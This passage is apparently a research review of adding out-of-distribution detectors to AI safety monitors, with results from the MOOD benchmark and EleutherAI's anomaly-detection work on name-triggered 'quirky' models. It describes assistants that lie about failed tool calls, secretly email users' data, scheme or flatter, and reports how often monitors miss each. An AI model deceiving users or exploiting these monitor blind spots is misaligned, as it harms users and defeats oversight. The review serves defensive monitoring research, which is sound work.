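A developer can make borderline outliers instead of searching for them. Tang and colleagues (2026), whose method reduced a classifier's confidence on house numbers to 13%, blend pairs of training images. A neural network first compresses each image into a short list of numbers, its code. Optimal transport then divides a continuous cloud of points equally among the codes, moving the points as little as possible in total. The method finds neighbouring shares whose codes point in very different directions, blends the two codes, and turns the result back into an image. This image often has features of two classes and serves as an outlier in training.

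The effect was much smaller on outliers that resembled the familiar data. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence fell from 86% to 49% on textures, but only from 86% to 65% on CIFAR-100. House numbers don't look much like blends of animals and vehicles, so the large drop in confidence on them is good evidence that training on blends can help with dissimilar outliers. It may have helped because blended images tend to be blurry and house numbers are also fairly smooth, but Tang and colleagues didn't test this.

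The method was less successful on a larger scale. With ImageNet as the familiar data, FPR@95 improved by at most 3.6 percentage points on five collections and got slightly worse on textures. In Tang and colleagues' tables, the error rate on familiar images rises from 5.8% to 7.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 23.0% to 27.7% for CIFAR-100, although they write that accuracy doesn't suffer.

### Negative labels

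Another method, NegLabel, uses a model that matches images with text. It compares an image with the names of the familiar classes and with thousands of other words, called negative labels. It converts each match into a positive number, then divides the total for the class names by the total for the class names and negative labels together. If the class names add up to 30 and the negative labels to 10, the image scores 30/40, or 0.75. A low score suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

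*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds training on artificial borderline outliers. A language model lists the background objects in a familiar photograph, such as the bamboo and railing around a panda. Guided by an energy score, an image generator then repaints the photograph around those objects until the panda is gone but the scene still looks similar. The researchers use these images to adjust the system's representations of images and of about half the negative labels.

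With ImageNet as the familiar data, average FPR@95 fell from 25.4% for NegLabel to 14.3%. Almost all of the gain came from two of the four test collections. The rate fell from 36% to 12% on Places and from 44% to 23% on textures, but barely changed on SUN, another collection of scenes. On a separate benchmark, it fell by 8.6 percentage points for far outliers and by only 3.1 for near ones, which is surprising for a method designed to help near the boundary. The artificial images may resemble some far outliers more closely than near ones, since removing the main object often leaves a background or a surface. A near outlier is more likely to show a new object that resembles a familiar one.

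Emphasising difficult outliers could also make detectors worse at recognising easier ones. When Li, Jiang and colleagues adjusted more than about 7,000 of the 11,000 negative labels, the system began to misclassify easier outliers. In earlier work by Hendrycks and colleagues, giving difficult outliers more weight improved detection of the most difficult anomalies but made detection of noise slightly worse.

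Newer work tries to choose better negative labels without training on outlier images. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) found that the fern genus "Amauropelta" could match a photograph of a triceratops better than the word "triceratops" did. The paper's method keeps a word only if it is farther from the average image of every familiar class than that class's own name is. It also turns test images that it confidently rejects into more negative labels. Compared with earlier methods, it lowered FPR@95 by 3.5 percentage points on one ImageNet benchmark and raised AUROC by 5.5 points on a benchmark of near outliers.

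These additional labels come from the test outliers, so they resemble them. This could help a deployed system that receives many similar outliers, but it can't help with the first one, and it works only if the detector already rejects some of them correctly.

Some of the chosen words may still describe familiar classes. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats the dictionary as a mixture where a share τ of the words are close to familiar classes and the rest are truly negative. If the average match is 5 over the whole dictionary and 20 over words close to familiar classes, and τ is 0.1, the average for truly negative words is (5 − 0.1 × 20)/0.9, or about 3.3. This method doesn't require labelled words, but the developer has to guess τ.

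Xu et al. and Peng et al. both rely on a model trained on a huge number of captioned images. A general dictionary has words for most things people photograph, so most test outliers probably have a fairly close match among the negative labels. This makes the methods useful for images, but they offer little evidence about inputs that nobody has a word for.

### The cost in accuracy

Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using a subset of ImageNet classes as outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection of images from most datasets with new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs.

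The same training reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on tests that kept the familiar classes but changed the source or quality of the images, for example by adding blur, fog or noise. Accuracy on ordinary test images also fell. The researchers argue that this is a direct result of teaching the classifier to be uncertain about a large set of inputs. A foggy photograph of a truck, for example, may resemble the outliers even though it still shows a truck.

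This would be a serious problem for a monitor. If a developer used foreign-language chats as outliers, a Swahili attack that used to score 0.95 might score close to 0.5, and so might the harmless Swahili joke. The monitor would miss the attack at a high threshold and flag both the attack and the joke at a threshold as low as the ones in Biswas's experiment. An extra class for outliers avoids this problem.

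An extra class doesn't solve the problem of unseen outliers, though. Li and colleagues trained an outlier class on cups and skyscrapers, and it recognised bottles and cans but often missed hamsters and mice. To explain the difference, they used a language model to compare the class names, which is a rough guide to similarity. "Mouse", for instance, may be close to "keyboard", one of the familiar classes, although the pictures show animals. They also trained on only two classes of outliers, far fewer than anyone would use in practice, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that more variety helps.

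Another experiment by Li and colleagues gives a more general reason for doubt. They kept only the image features most useful for detecting one collection of outliers. Mahalanobis distance became better at detecting that collection but worse at detecting others. A detector that learns which features separate its training outliers from familiar data may therefore learn to ignore features it needs to detect other outliers.

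### Outlier exposure on text

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested three text classifiers, using Wikipedia sentences as training outliers and texts from other sources as test outliers. The table shows the share of familiar texts wrongly flagged when the detector catches 90% of the test outliers.

| Familiar texts | False alarms before | False alarms after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
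| Newsgroup posts, 20 topics | 42.4% | 4.9% | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Questions, 50 types | 43.5% | 0.8% | 0.821 | 0.993 |
| Film reviews, by sentiment | 74.9% | 27.3% | 0.616 | 0.893 |

These are large improvements, and the test outliers didn't come from Wikipedia. The weakest result was for the sentiment classifier, which is the most similar to a monitor because it has the fewest labels. Replacing the Wikipedia sentences with text from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, raised its AUROC only from 0.893 to 0.901, so the exact source mattered little here. But the classifiers were small networks that predate modern guard models, and telling film reviews from other text is much easier than noticing a lie about a failed function call.

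Detection was significantly worse when Hendrycks and colleagues didn't first make the Wikipedia sentences more like the familiar texts. They explain that a network can then reduce the loss by learning an easy cue that distinguishes the outliers. A monitor trained with Wikipedia articles as outliers might learn to recognise encyclopaedic writing, which wouldn't help it flag the playlist conversation because that is an ordinary chat.

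Borderline outliers are a reasonable remedy, but they are harder to define for text than for images. An image of a dog is clearly not a truck, but a chat with one unusual tool result might be an outlier or just a rare example of a familiar kind. A large pool of chats will also contain many that are entirely familiar. ATOM's selection step would tend to pick those, so a developer would have to skip or remove them. The developer would also need easy outliers, as Shankar and colleagues found with their medical filter.

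The larger difficulty is that conversations can be unfamiliar in many ways. They can be in a new language or a cipher, run to a million tokens, include a new tool, or hide an attack across many harmless-looking steps. A detector may learn to recognise each kind of unfamiliarity separately, without training on every combination. But if one kind is missing from the training outliers and has nothing in common with the others, training on them won't teach the detector to recognise it, and adding more outliers of the same kinds wouldn't help.

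A developer could measure this by reserving one whole kind of outlier, such as all conversations with failed function calls, for testing. Testing on new examples of the kinds used in training would make the detector look much better.

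## Does a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs improve a safety monitor?

A developer can supplement a monitor's harm score with a second score that measures how unfamiliar an input is. In the broadest test so far, this raised by about eight percentage points the share of unfamiliar harmful conversations that a monitor caught. Almost all of the gain came from four of the seven kinds of failure tested, and the monitor still missed nearly everything in the other three. The better of the two detectors tested also made the monitor flag almost every harmless conversation in a language missing from its training data.

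### Failures the monitor has never seen

MOOD, the benchmark that the playlist conversation comes from, tests this. Its designers, Feng and colleagues, first had to find failures that a monitor had never seen. Companies train their guard models on vast safety datasets, so a researcher would have to discover several new kinds of failure to test one on unfamiliar inputs. Developers would then probably train their next models on those failures, and the benchmark would soon be out of date.

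Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on 85,164 conversations and deliberately left certain known failures out of the training data. They took user prompts from a public dataset and had a language model answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent. A second model then rated the harm, and its ratings determined the "safe" and "unsafe" labels.

Four of the seven held-out test sets contain unfamiliar prompts:

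- **Jailbreaks.** In one, the user asks in a simple cipher how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system.
- **Lies about tools.** The assistant invents a function or hides an error, as in the playlist conversation.
- **Hidden tool calls.** A user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant answers but also secretly emails the user's profile and chat log.
- **Insecure code.** The assistant writes a web application that lets an attacker tamper with its database.

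The other three pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar responses:

- **Scheming.** The assistant's written reasoning contains a plan to harm the user without arousing suspicion.
- **Extreme sycophancy.** The assistant congratulates a user who claims to have murdered 13 people.
- **Controlling.** The assistant subtly steers the user towards self-damaging choices.

Feng and colleagues checked that the training data lacked these failures by having a language model search samples of it for each set's defining property. The model flagged 0.3% to 2.9% of the guard models' training conversations for six of the sets and 7.8% for the controlling set. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the model. Even so, the controlling set may be the most familiar of the seven, and the guard models also did best on it.

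They set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, or about 22 of them.

### Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens, the usual definition is

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on only the safe training conversations, so that conversations unlike them should have a higher perplexity. Perplexity is a raw likelihood corrected for length. If the model gives every token in a conversation a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8, whatever the conversation's length. They did not test a likelihood ratio, which worked much better than raw likelihood in most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

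The Mahalanobis distance uses hidden states instead. Let *h* be the hidden state of a conversation, *μ* the average hidden state of the safe training conversations, and Σ their covariance matrix, which describes how much the hidden states vary in each direction. Then

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

Suppose a hidden state has two independent features, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input that is 10 away from the average on the first feature has a distance of 1 standard deviation, while an input that is 5 away on the second has a distance of 5. In the three-feature monitor, the ten failed calls would be extremely far from the training data because they differ from it on a feature that never varied in training. A guard model's hidden states may not represent such a feature as clearly.

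### Adding the two scores

The harm score and the OOD score have different scales. Mahalanobis distances in MOOD typically range from 50 to 100, while a guard model's logits are much smaller. Feng and colleagues combine them with a weight λ:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

They set λ, the weight on unfamiliarity, as high as possible without reducing recall on familiar harmful conversations. This avoids tuning λ on outliers, which would make the outliers in the test less unfamiliar.

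The table shows how this works with made-up numbers, a λ of 0.1 and a threshold of 4.

| Conversation | Guard logit | Distance | Combined score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless chat | −5 | 60 | 1.0 | No |
| Familiar harmful request | 3 | 62 | 9.2 | Yes |
| Lie with an unusual hidden state | −4 | 95 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Lie with an ordinary hidden state | −4 | 61 | 2.1 | No |
| Harmless joke in a new language | −6 | 120 | 6.0 | Yes |

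The guard model rates both lies as safe, and the detector catches only the one with an unusual hidden state. The monitor also flags the joke, because a large distance can outweigh a very low harm score.

### What the detectors caught

The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. The ensemble consists of five guard models and uses the highest of their scores.

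| Test set | Guard model | Ensemble | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful conversations | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lies about tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
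| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| **Average of all eight** | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| **Average of the seven unfamiliar sets** | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report that using both detectors together raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. That average includes the familiar harmful conversations, where recall had little room to improve. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. The monitor was therefore worse at catching unforeseen failures than the published average suggests, but the detectors helped slightly more.

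Feng and colleagues use a lie much like the one about the playlist to illustrate how a detector could catch what a guard model misses. A function call to add a task to a to-do list fails, and the assistant tells the user that it succeeded. Yet with both detectors, the monitor flagged only 0.7% of lies about tools, compared with 1% of ordinary safe conversations. Adding perplexity to the Mahalanobis detector also cut recall on hidden tool calls from 8.5% to 2.2%. Function calls follow a rigid format that is probably easy to predict, so they may have lower perplexity than ordinary chat.

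The *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* gives different figures from the paper for the same methods. In its entries of 18 May 2026, guard plus Mahalanobis catches 17.4% of lies about tools, while the paper of 26 May gives 2.7%. Neither source explains the discrepancy, but detection of these lies is poor by either figure. On the leaderboard, guard plus Mahalanobis averages 46.7% over all eight sets, slightly above the 46.5% for the guard with both detectors, so it's unclear whether perplexity adds anything once a monitor has the Mahalanobis detector.

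The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model. Its members were supposed to disagree about unfamiliar conversations, but their scores were highly correlated. Li and colleagues give a more general reason not to rely on disagreement. Disagreement reflects uncertainty about which classifier the training data support, and this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs can still appear just as easily. They tested a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks that averages over many plausible settings of its weights. It got worse at detecting outliers as they gave it more familiar training data.

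Feng and colleagues also prompted a model to rate how certain it was that a conversation complied with a set of rules. Adding this rating to the guard model's score raised average recall over all eight sets to 41.2%, a smaller gain than adding either perplexity or Mahalanobis distance produced.

### Larger models

The Mahalanobis detector helped at every model size tested. The table gives the average over all eight sets for Gemma 2 and for Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba.

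| Model | Guard model | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 43.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |

The smallest Qwen model with both detectors slightly outperformed a guard model about 20 times its size. The Mahalanobis detector adds little computation because it uses hidden states that the guard model already computes, while the perplexity detector requires a second language model. But adding both detectors improved Gemma 2 27B by only 0.4 percentage points. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings didn't suit this model.

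The benefit also depends on how many false alarms a developer accepts. For Gemma 2 9B, adding the Mahalanobis detector raised average recall from 44.1% to 56.3% at a 2% false-positive rate, but only from 33.7% to 34.9% at 0.5%. (The table with these figures disagrees slightly with the main results at 1%, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.)

### Why some failures look familiar

Perplexity is based on an average over all tokens, so a few surprising tokens have little effect on it in a long conversation. The same kind of dilution caused Kramár and colleagues' probes to miss attacks in million-token prompts. Suppose the negative log-probability of an ordinary token averages 2, which gives a perplexity of 7.4. If a 1,000-token conversation contains ten surprising tokens with a value of 8, the average rises to 2.06 and the perplexity to only 7.8. A sycophantic reply in which half the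 tokens have a value of 4 and the rest average 2 would have a perplexity of 20. Feng and colleagues examined individual tokens and found many surprising ones in a sycophantic reply but very few in a conversation with a function call. Taking the highest average over a short window, as one of the Gemini probes did, might help, but Feng and colleagues did not test it.

For the Mahalanobis detector, Feng and colleagues plotted the hidden states of the Qwen2.5 32B guard model along the two directions in which the states varied most. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Many unfamiliar conversations lay near the same line. They explain that a model's hidden states can lose distinctions that didn't matter in training, so that a new kind of conversation looks like a familiar one.

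They also write that the detector helped most on the sets farthest from this line, insecure code and the two kinds of function-call deception, but this is true only of relative improvement. Recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative gain, while recall on jailbreaks rose by more percentage points, from 32.0% to 54.2%. The collapse can explain why sycophantic replies look familiar, but not why the detector missed nearly all the insecure code, which was far from the line in the plot.

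Li and colleagues offer a possible explanation from image recognition. They divide the errors of distance-based detectors into those caused by overlapping features and those caused by irrelevant features.

Feature overlap, the same problem as the collapse, can make unfamiliar inputs hard to detect. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

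Irrelevant features can hide a difference that the network records. Suppose every feature of a familiar input varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. With 10 features, the squared distance from the mean averages 10, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. An outlier that is unusual on one feature by 5 standard deviations adds 25 to this, which is easy to notice. With 1,000 features, the squared distance averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45, so an increase of 25 is within the ordinary variation. Insecure code could therefore stand out in a plot of two directions but have an ordinary distance over thousands, although nobody has checked this for MOOD.

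Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that sees labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features, to measure how much each problem matters. They treat its errors on new examples as unavoidable for any detector that uses those features, though this is only an estimate because a more flexible classifier might do better. Even with the largest network they tested, the oracle's AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect on a difficult collection of new classes.

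They then gave the Mahalanobis detector a smaller advantage, letting it use only the directions most helpful for detecting the outliers in the test. Its AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. For one family of networks, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the same selection made the detector worse at recognising other outliers, so a developer can't use it without knowing the outliers in advance. Methods for discounting irrelevant directions using familiar data alone gave little or no benefit for that family of networks.

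Li and colleagues also tested a sum of Mahalanobis distance and classifier confidence, similar to the sum in MOOD. Their sum improved detection of textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on two other collections.

Fine-tuning a guard model may reduce the second problem while worsening the first. Feng and colleagues compared hidden states from the original Gemma 2 9B with those from the guard model fine-tuned from it. When they used the last token of each conversation, average recall was 39.4% with the original model and 44.8% with the guard model. Training on "safe" and "unsafe" labels probably shrinks variation unrelated to harm, which makes some harmful outliers easier to see, but it could also erase signs of a failure that nobody labelled.

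### Anomalies in a model's own behaviour

Another approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, looks for unusual hidden states in the monitored model itself. It is meant to detect when a model produces its answers abnormally, without knowing the cause in advance. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested it for the research group EleutherAI in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*.

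The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to behave differently depending on a name in the prompt. The models answered as well as they could when the name came from one group, which includes "Alice", and followed an unreliable rule when it came from another, which includes "Bob". The researchers fitted detectors to the models' hidden states on easy questions with names from Alice's group. They then tested whether the detectors could tell the two kinds of behaviour apart on hard questions with new names.

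On arithmetic, the detectors worked well for both Llama and Mistral, with average AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.97. On the other five subjects, their average AUROC for Llama was between 0.42 and 0.53, which is close to guessing. Llama had not properly learned the Bob-like behaviour in three of those subjects, so there was little to detect. But it had learned the behaviour for questions about city populations, where the detectors averaged 0.49 on Llama, compared with 0.91 on Mistral.

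Replacing the Mahalanobis distance with another detector barely changed these results. One alternative compares an input with its nearest neighbours in the trusted data, and another counts internal features that the input activates but the trusted data never did. Across subjects and layers, their AUROCs correlated with the Mahalanobis detector's at 0.97 and 0.99. Detectors based on how strongly each part of the network influences the answer had a lower correlation (0.60), but simply combining them with the others didn't improve performance.

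EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* traces the failures to the hidden states. The detectors worked when the average states for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts were far apart relative to the overall spread, and Llama's were closer together than Mistral's. A model can therefore behave abnormally in a way that matters without any of these detectors reliably flagging it. EleutherAI gave the work lower priority after these results. The tasks were simple and artificial and the models were small, so the detectors might perform better elsewhere. Still, the results support Li and colleagues' point that a detector can't recover a difference that the features barely contain.

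### Is broader training data enough?

Commercial guard models learn from many more kinds of failure than the ones in MOOD, and enough variety might make a separate detector unnecessary. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding MOOD's test sets to the training data.

First they trained seven guard models, each on one additional kind of failure. For each test set, they counted a conversation as caught if any of the six models trained on a different kind flagged it (the "union"). Then they trained one model on all six other kinds together ("all-but-one"). Similarity between two test sets would help both approaches, so any advantage of all-but-one over the union should come from learning from varied failures together.

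| Test set | Original guard | Guard + both detectors | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Lies about tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 2.2% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 89.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

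These results are for Gemma 2 9B. Training on varied failures together helped a lot with detecting scheming and hidden tool calls, but little or not at all with the rest. Only detection of scheming improved in all six models. For Qwen2.5 32B, the union caught 27.8% of lies about tools, while all-but-one caught 7.3%. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on diverse data alone.

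The union has an unfair advantage, though, because each of its six models may flag a different 1% of safe conversations, for a total of up to 6%. The benefit of diversity may therefore be larger than this comparison suggests.

The results also support broader data more strongly than Feng and colleagues' conclusion suggests. Across the seven sets, all-but-one caught an average of 51.8% of harmful conversations, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. Much of that lead comes from the two kinds of function-call deception, which resemble each other. Without them, the averages are 58.3% and 54.3%, and scheming accounts for the remaining lead. Feng and colleagues don't report results for the combination a developer would most want to know about, a broadly trained guard model with a detector added.

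Some of the improvement on function calls may also come from a shortcut. The added conversations are all harmful, so a guard model could learn to treat function calls themselves as a sign of harm. MOOD has no set of honest function calls that would reveal this. Hard negatives would help because the guard model would have to distinguish honest calls from deceptive ones.

### The cost of flagging what is new

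The only harmless unfamiliar conversations in MOOD are the 500 chats translated into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them on its own, 10.9% with perplexity added, and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis detector added. A company that used the Mahalanobis monitor for customers in a new country would have to review nearly every conversation. This monitor also caught only 1.8% of the insecure code, so distance in the model's hidden states can be a poor sign of danger.

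Inputs can also look unfamiliar just because they are difficult. In an earlier post on the same project, EleutherAI plotted hidden states from the middle of Mistral 7B for questions about city populations. The hidden states for hard questions that the model answered normally were far from those for the easy questions used to fit the detector, perhaps because the hard questions were about smaller cities. This shift was in a different direction from the abnormal behaviour, and a Mahalanobis detector that combined all layers still separated normal from abnormal answers perfectly. Detectors that used a single layer had an average AUROC of only 0.64. A detector fitted to easy harmless chats could similarly mistake a difficult but harmless chat for an anomaly.

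Feng and colleagues reduced false alarms on harmless inputs by adding 20 harmless Swahili chats to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector. The share of Swahili chats that the monitor flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, while its average recall on harmful conversations stayed at 44.8%.

A short calculation shows why so few examples can be enough. Suppose the Swahili chats all lie at a distance *δ* from the average in one direction, where familiar chats have a standard deviation of 1. If they make up a small share *p* of the detector's data, the variance in that direction rises to about 1 + *pδ*², and their distance falls to

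$$\delta' \approx \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1 + p\,\delta^2}}$$

If *δ* = 100 and 20 of 40,000 chats are in Swahili, *p* is 0.0005 and the distance falls from 100 to about 41. Those 20 chats barely change the average, but they make the detector treat large variation in that direction as normal.

The detector becomes less likely to flag anything that lies in the same direction, including harmful conversations in Swahili. Recall stayed the same in MOOD, but none of its seven sets of failures is in Swahili, so the test couldn't have shown a drop in recall there. If the guard model doesn't understand harmful Swahili, the detector was the only protection, and the 20 harmless chats may have weakened it.

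Adding harmless examples to the data used to fit a detector thus has the opposite effect from training it to treat the same texts as borderline outliers. If a developer fits the detector on hard negatives such as honest reports of failed function calls, it will stop flagging honest reports, but it will also score lies about failed calls as less unusual. If the developer uses those reports only to train the guard model, the detector may keep flagging every report of a failed call, honest or not.

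## When should a monitor abstain, and what happens next?

A monitor can pass an input, block it, or abstain, which means handing the case to a stronger model, a person or a safe default. The usual rule for abstaining relies on the harm score, so it works for doubtful inputs but can fail for unfamiliar ones.

### A rule based on costs

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. It picks whichever action has the lowest expected cost. Suppose a missed attack costs 50, blocking a harmless input costs 5 and a review costs 1, and suppose reviewers are always right. If *h* is the probability that an input is harmful, the expected costs are

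$$\text{pass: } 50h \qquad\quad \text{block: } 5(1-h) \qquad\quad \text{review: } 1$$

Passing has a lower expected loss than review when 50*h* is below 1, or *h* is below 0.02. Blocking has a lower expected loss than review when 5(1 − *h*) is below 1, or *h* is above 0.8. Inputs with *h* between these thresholds should go to review. Without reviewers, the developer would switch from passing to blocking at *h* = 5/55, or about 0.09, where either action has an expected loss of about 4.5. Review is therefore worthwhile only if its expected loss is lower than that.

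The rule requires the true probability of harm, but the monitor can supply only its harm score. The lie about the playlist, an unfamiliar harmful input, could easily score 0.018. The calculated loss from passing it would then be 50 × 0.018, or 0.9. Because that is less than 1, the monitor would pass it, and the actual loss would be 50.

A single miss doesn't show that the rule is wrong, because 18 in every 1,000 inputs with this score are expected to be harmful. The rule fails where the scores are miscalibrated, such as when the harmful share is higher among unfamiliar inputs. If 10% of the unfamiliar inputs scored 0.018 are harmful, passing one has an expected loss of 5, compared with 1 for a review.

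Lowering the threshold is a weak remedy. In Biswas's experiment, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model gave hidden hijacks an average score of 0.003. A threshold low enough to send most of them to review could also send many ordinary conversations.

### Risk and coverage

Researchers call this problem selective classification, and they compare abstention rules with a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs that the monitor handles alone, and risk is its error rate on those inputs. For example, a monitor that makes 60 errors on 1,000 inputs has a risk of 6% at full coverage. If it abstains on the 200 inputs it is least confident about, and these include 45 of the errors, coverage falls to 80% and risk falls to 15/800, or 1.9%. Each confidence threshold gives one point on the curve, and a smaller area under the curve is better.

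When a monitor makes confident errors, abstaining more often can raise its risk. If the 15 remaining errors all have a confidence of 0.99, the monitor could abstain on another 400 inputs without removing any of those errors. The risk on the 400 inputs it still judges would then rise to 15/400, or 3.8%.

When the test includes unfamiliar inputs, researchers also have to decide what counts as an error. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li et al.) counts every outlier that the system accepts and every familiar input that it accepts but mislabels. This is reasonable for an image classifier that has no correct label for an outlier. But a monitor can correctly pass an unfamiliar input, such as a harmless joke in Swahili, and this measure would count that as an error.

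*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that help aircraft find the runway. It distinguishes out-of-distribution inputs from out-of-model-scope inputs, on which a particular model is unreliable. Being out-of-distribution is at best a rough proxy for being out-of-model-scope, because models get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong. A developer would prefer a monitor to abstain on out-of-model-scope inputs, but identifying them requires labelled examples of unfamiliar inputs.

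### Combining doubt and unfamiliarity

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best possible rule for a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Let *c*<sub>in</sub> be the cost of abstaining on a familiar input, *c*<sub>out</sub> the cost of accepting an unfamiliar one, and 1 − *c*<sub>in</sub> − *c*<sub>out</sub> the cost of mislabelling a familiar one. Let *m(x)* be the probability of the most likely label for a familiar input *x*. Abstaining on *x* then adds *c*<sub>in</sub>*p*<sub>in</sub>(*x*) to the total cost, while accepting it adds

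$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,(1-m(x)) + c_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$$

The system should abstain when accepting costs more. Dividing both sides by *p*<sub>in</sub>(*x*) gives the rule:

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,(1-m(x)) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

The first term measures uncertainty about the label. The second is a density ratio, which an ideal outlier detector also estimates. If *c*<sub>out</sub> is zero, the second term disappears, leaving Chow's rule for the case where all errors are equally bad. The table applies the full rule to made-up inputs, with *c*<sub>in</sub> = 0.1 and *c*<sub>out</sub> = 0.3.

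| Input | Label doubt, 1 − *m* | Density ratio | Left side | Abstain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.015 | No |
| Ambiguous refusal message | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.183 | Yes |
| Lie about the playlist | 0.02 | 2 | 0.612 | Yes |
| Slightly doubtful and slightly odd | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.120 | Yes |

Chow's rule would accept the lie because its label doubt is as low as an ordinary chat's. The combined rule abstains on the last input because the two terms, 0.06 each, add up to 0.12, which is above the threshold of 0.1. A system that compared each term with 0.1 separately would accept that input. Li and colleagues' double scoring uses separate thresholds in this way.

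Confidence can't replace the density ratio. Suppose an input has a 90% chance of being of some new kind, a 9% chance of being familiar and safe, and a 1% chance of being familiar and harmful. A monitor whose only categories are the two familiar ones rescales 9 and 1 to add up to 100%, and reports 90% confidence in "safe". It would report the same confidence if the input had no chance of being new, a 90% chance of being familiar and safe, and a 10% chance of being familiar and harmful. Narasimhan and colleagues show that, for some distributions, no confidence threshold matches the best rule.

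Nobody knows *p*<sub>out</sub>, so Narasimhan and colleagues use existing OOD scores in place of the true ratio. They tested this with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and measured the area under a risk-coverage curve that also penalises accepted outliers, where lower is better. When the outliers were house numbers, one OOD score reduced the area from 0.318 for plain confidence to 0.204. When they were textures, the same score raised it from 0.350 to 0.461, while a different score lowered it to 0.241. So the form of the best rule is known, but how well it works depends on an OOD score that may suit one kind of outlier and not another.

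A monitor with three possible actions can correct its harm score *h* for unfamiliarity. Let *u* be the chance that an input is of a new kind, and *q* the share of new kinds that are harmful. The corrected probability of harm is (1 − *u*)*h* + *uq*. With *h* = 0.018, *u* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.1, it is 0.022, which is just enough to send the input to review. So even weak evidence of unfamiliarity can change the decision, but the developer has to guess *q*.

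### Conformal thresholds

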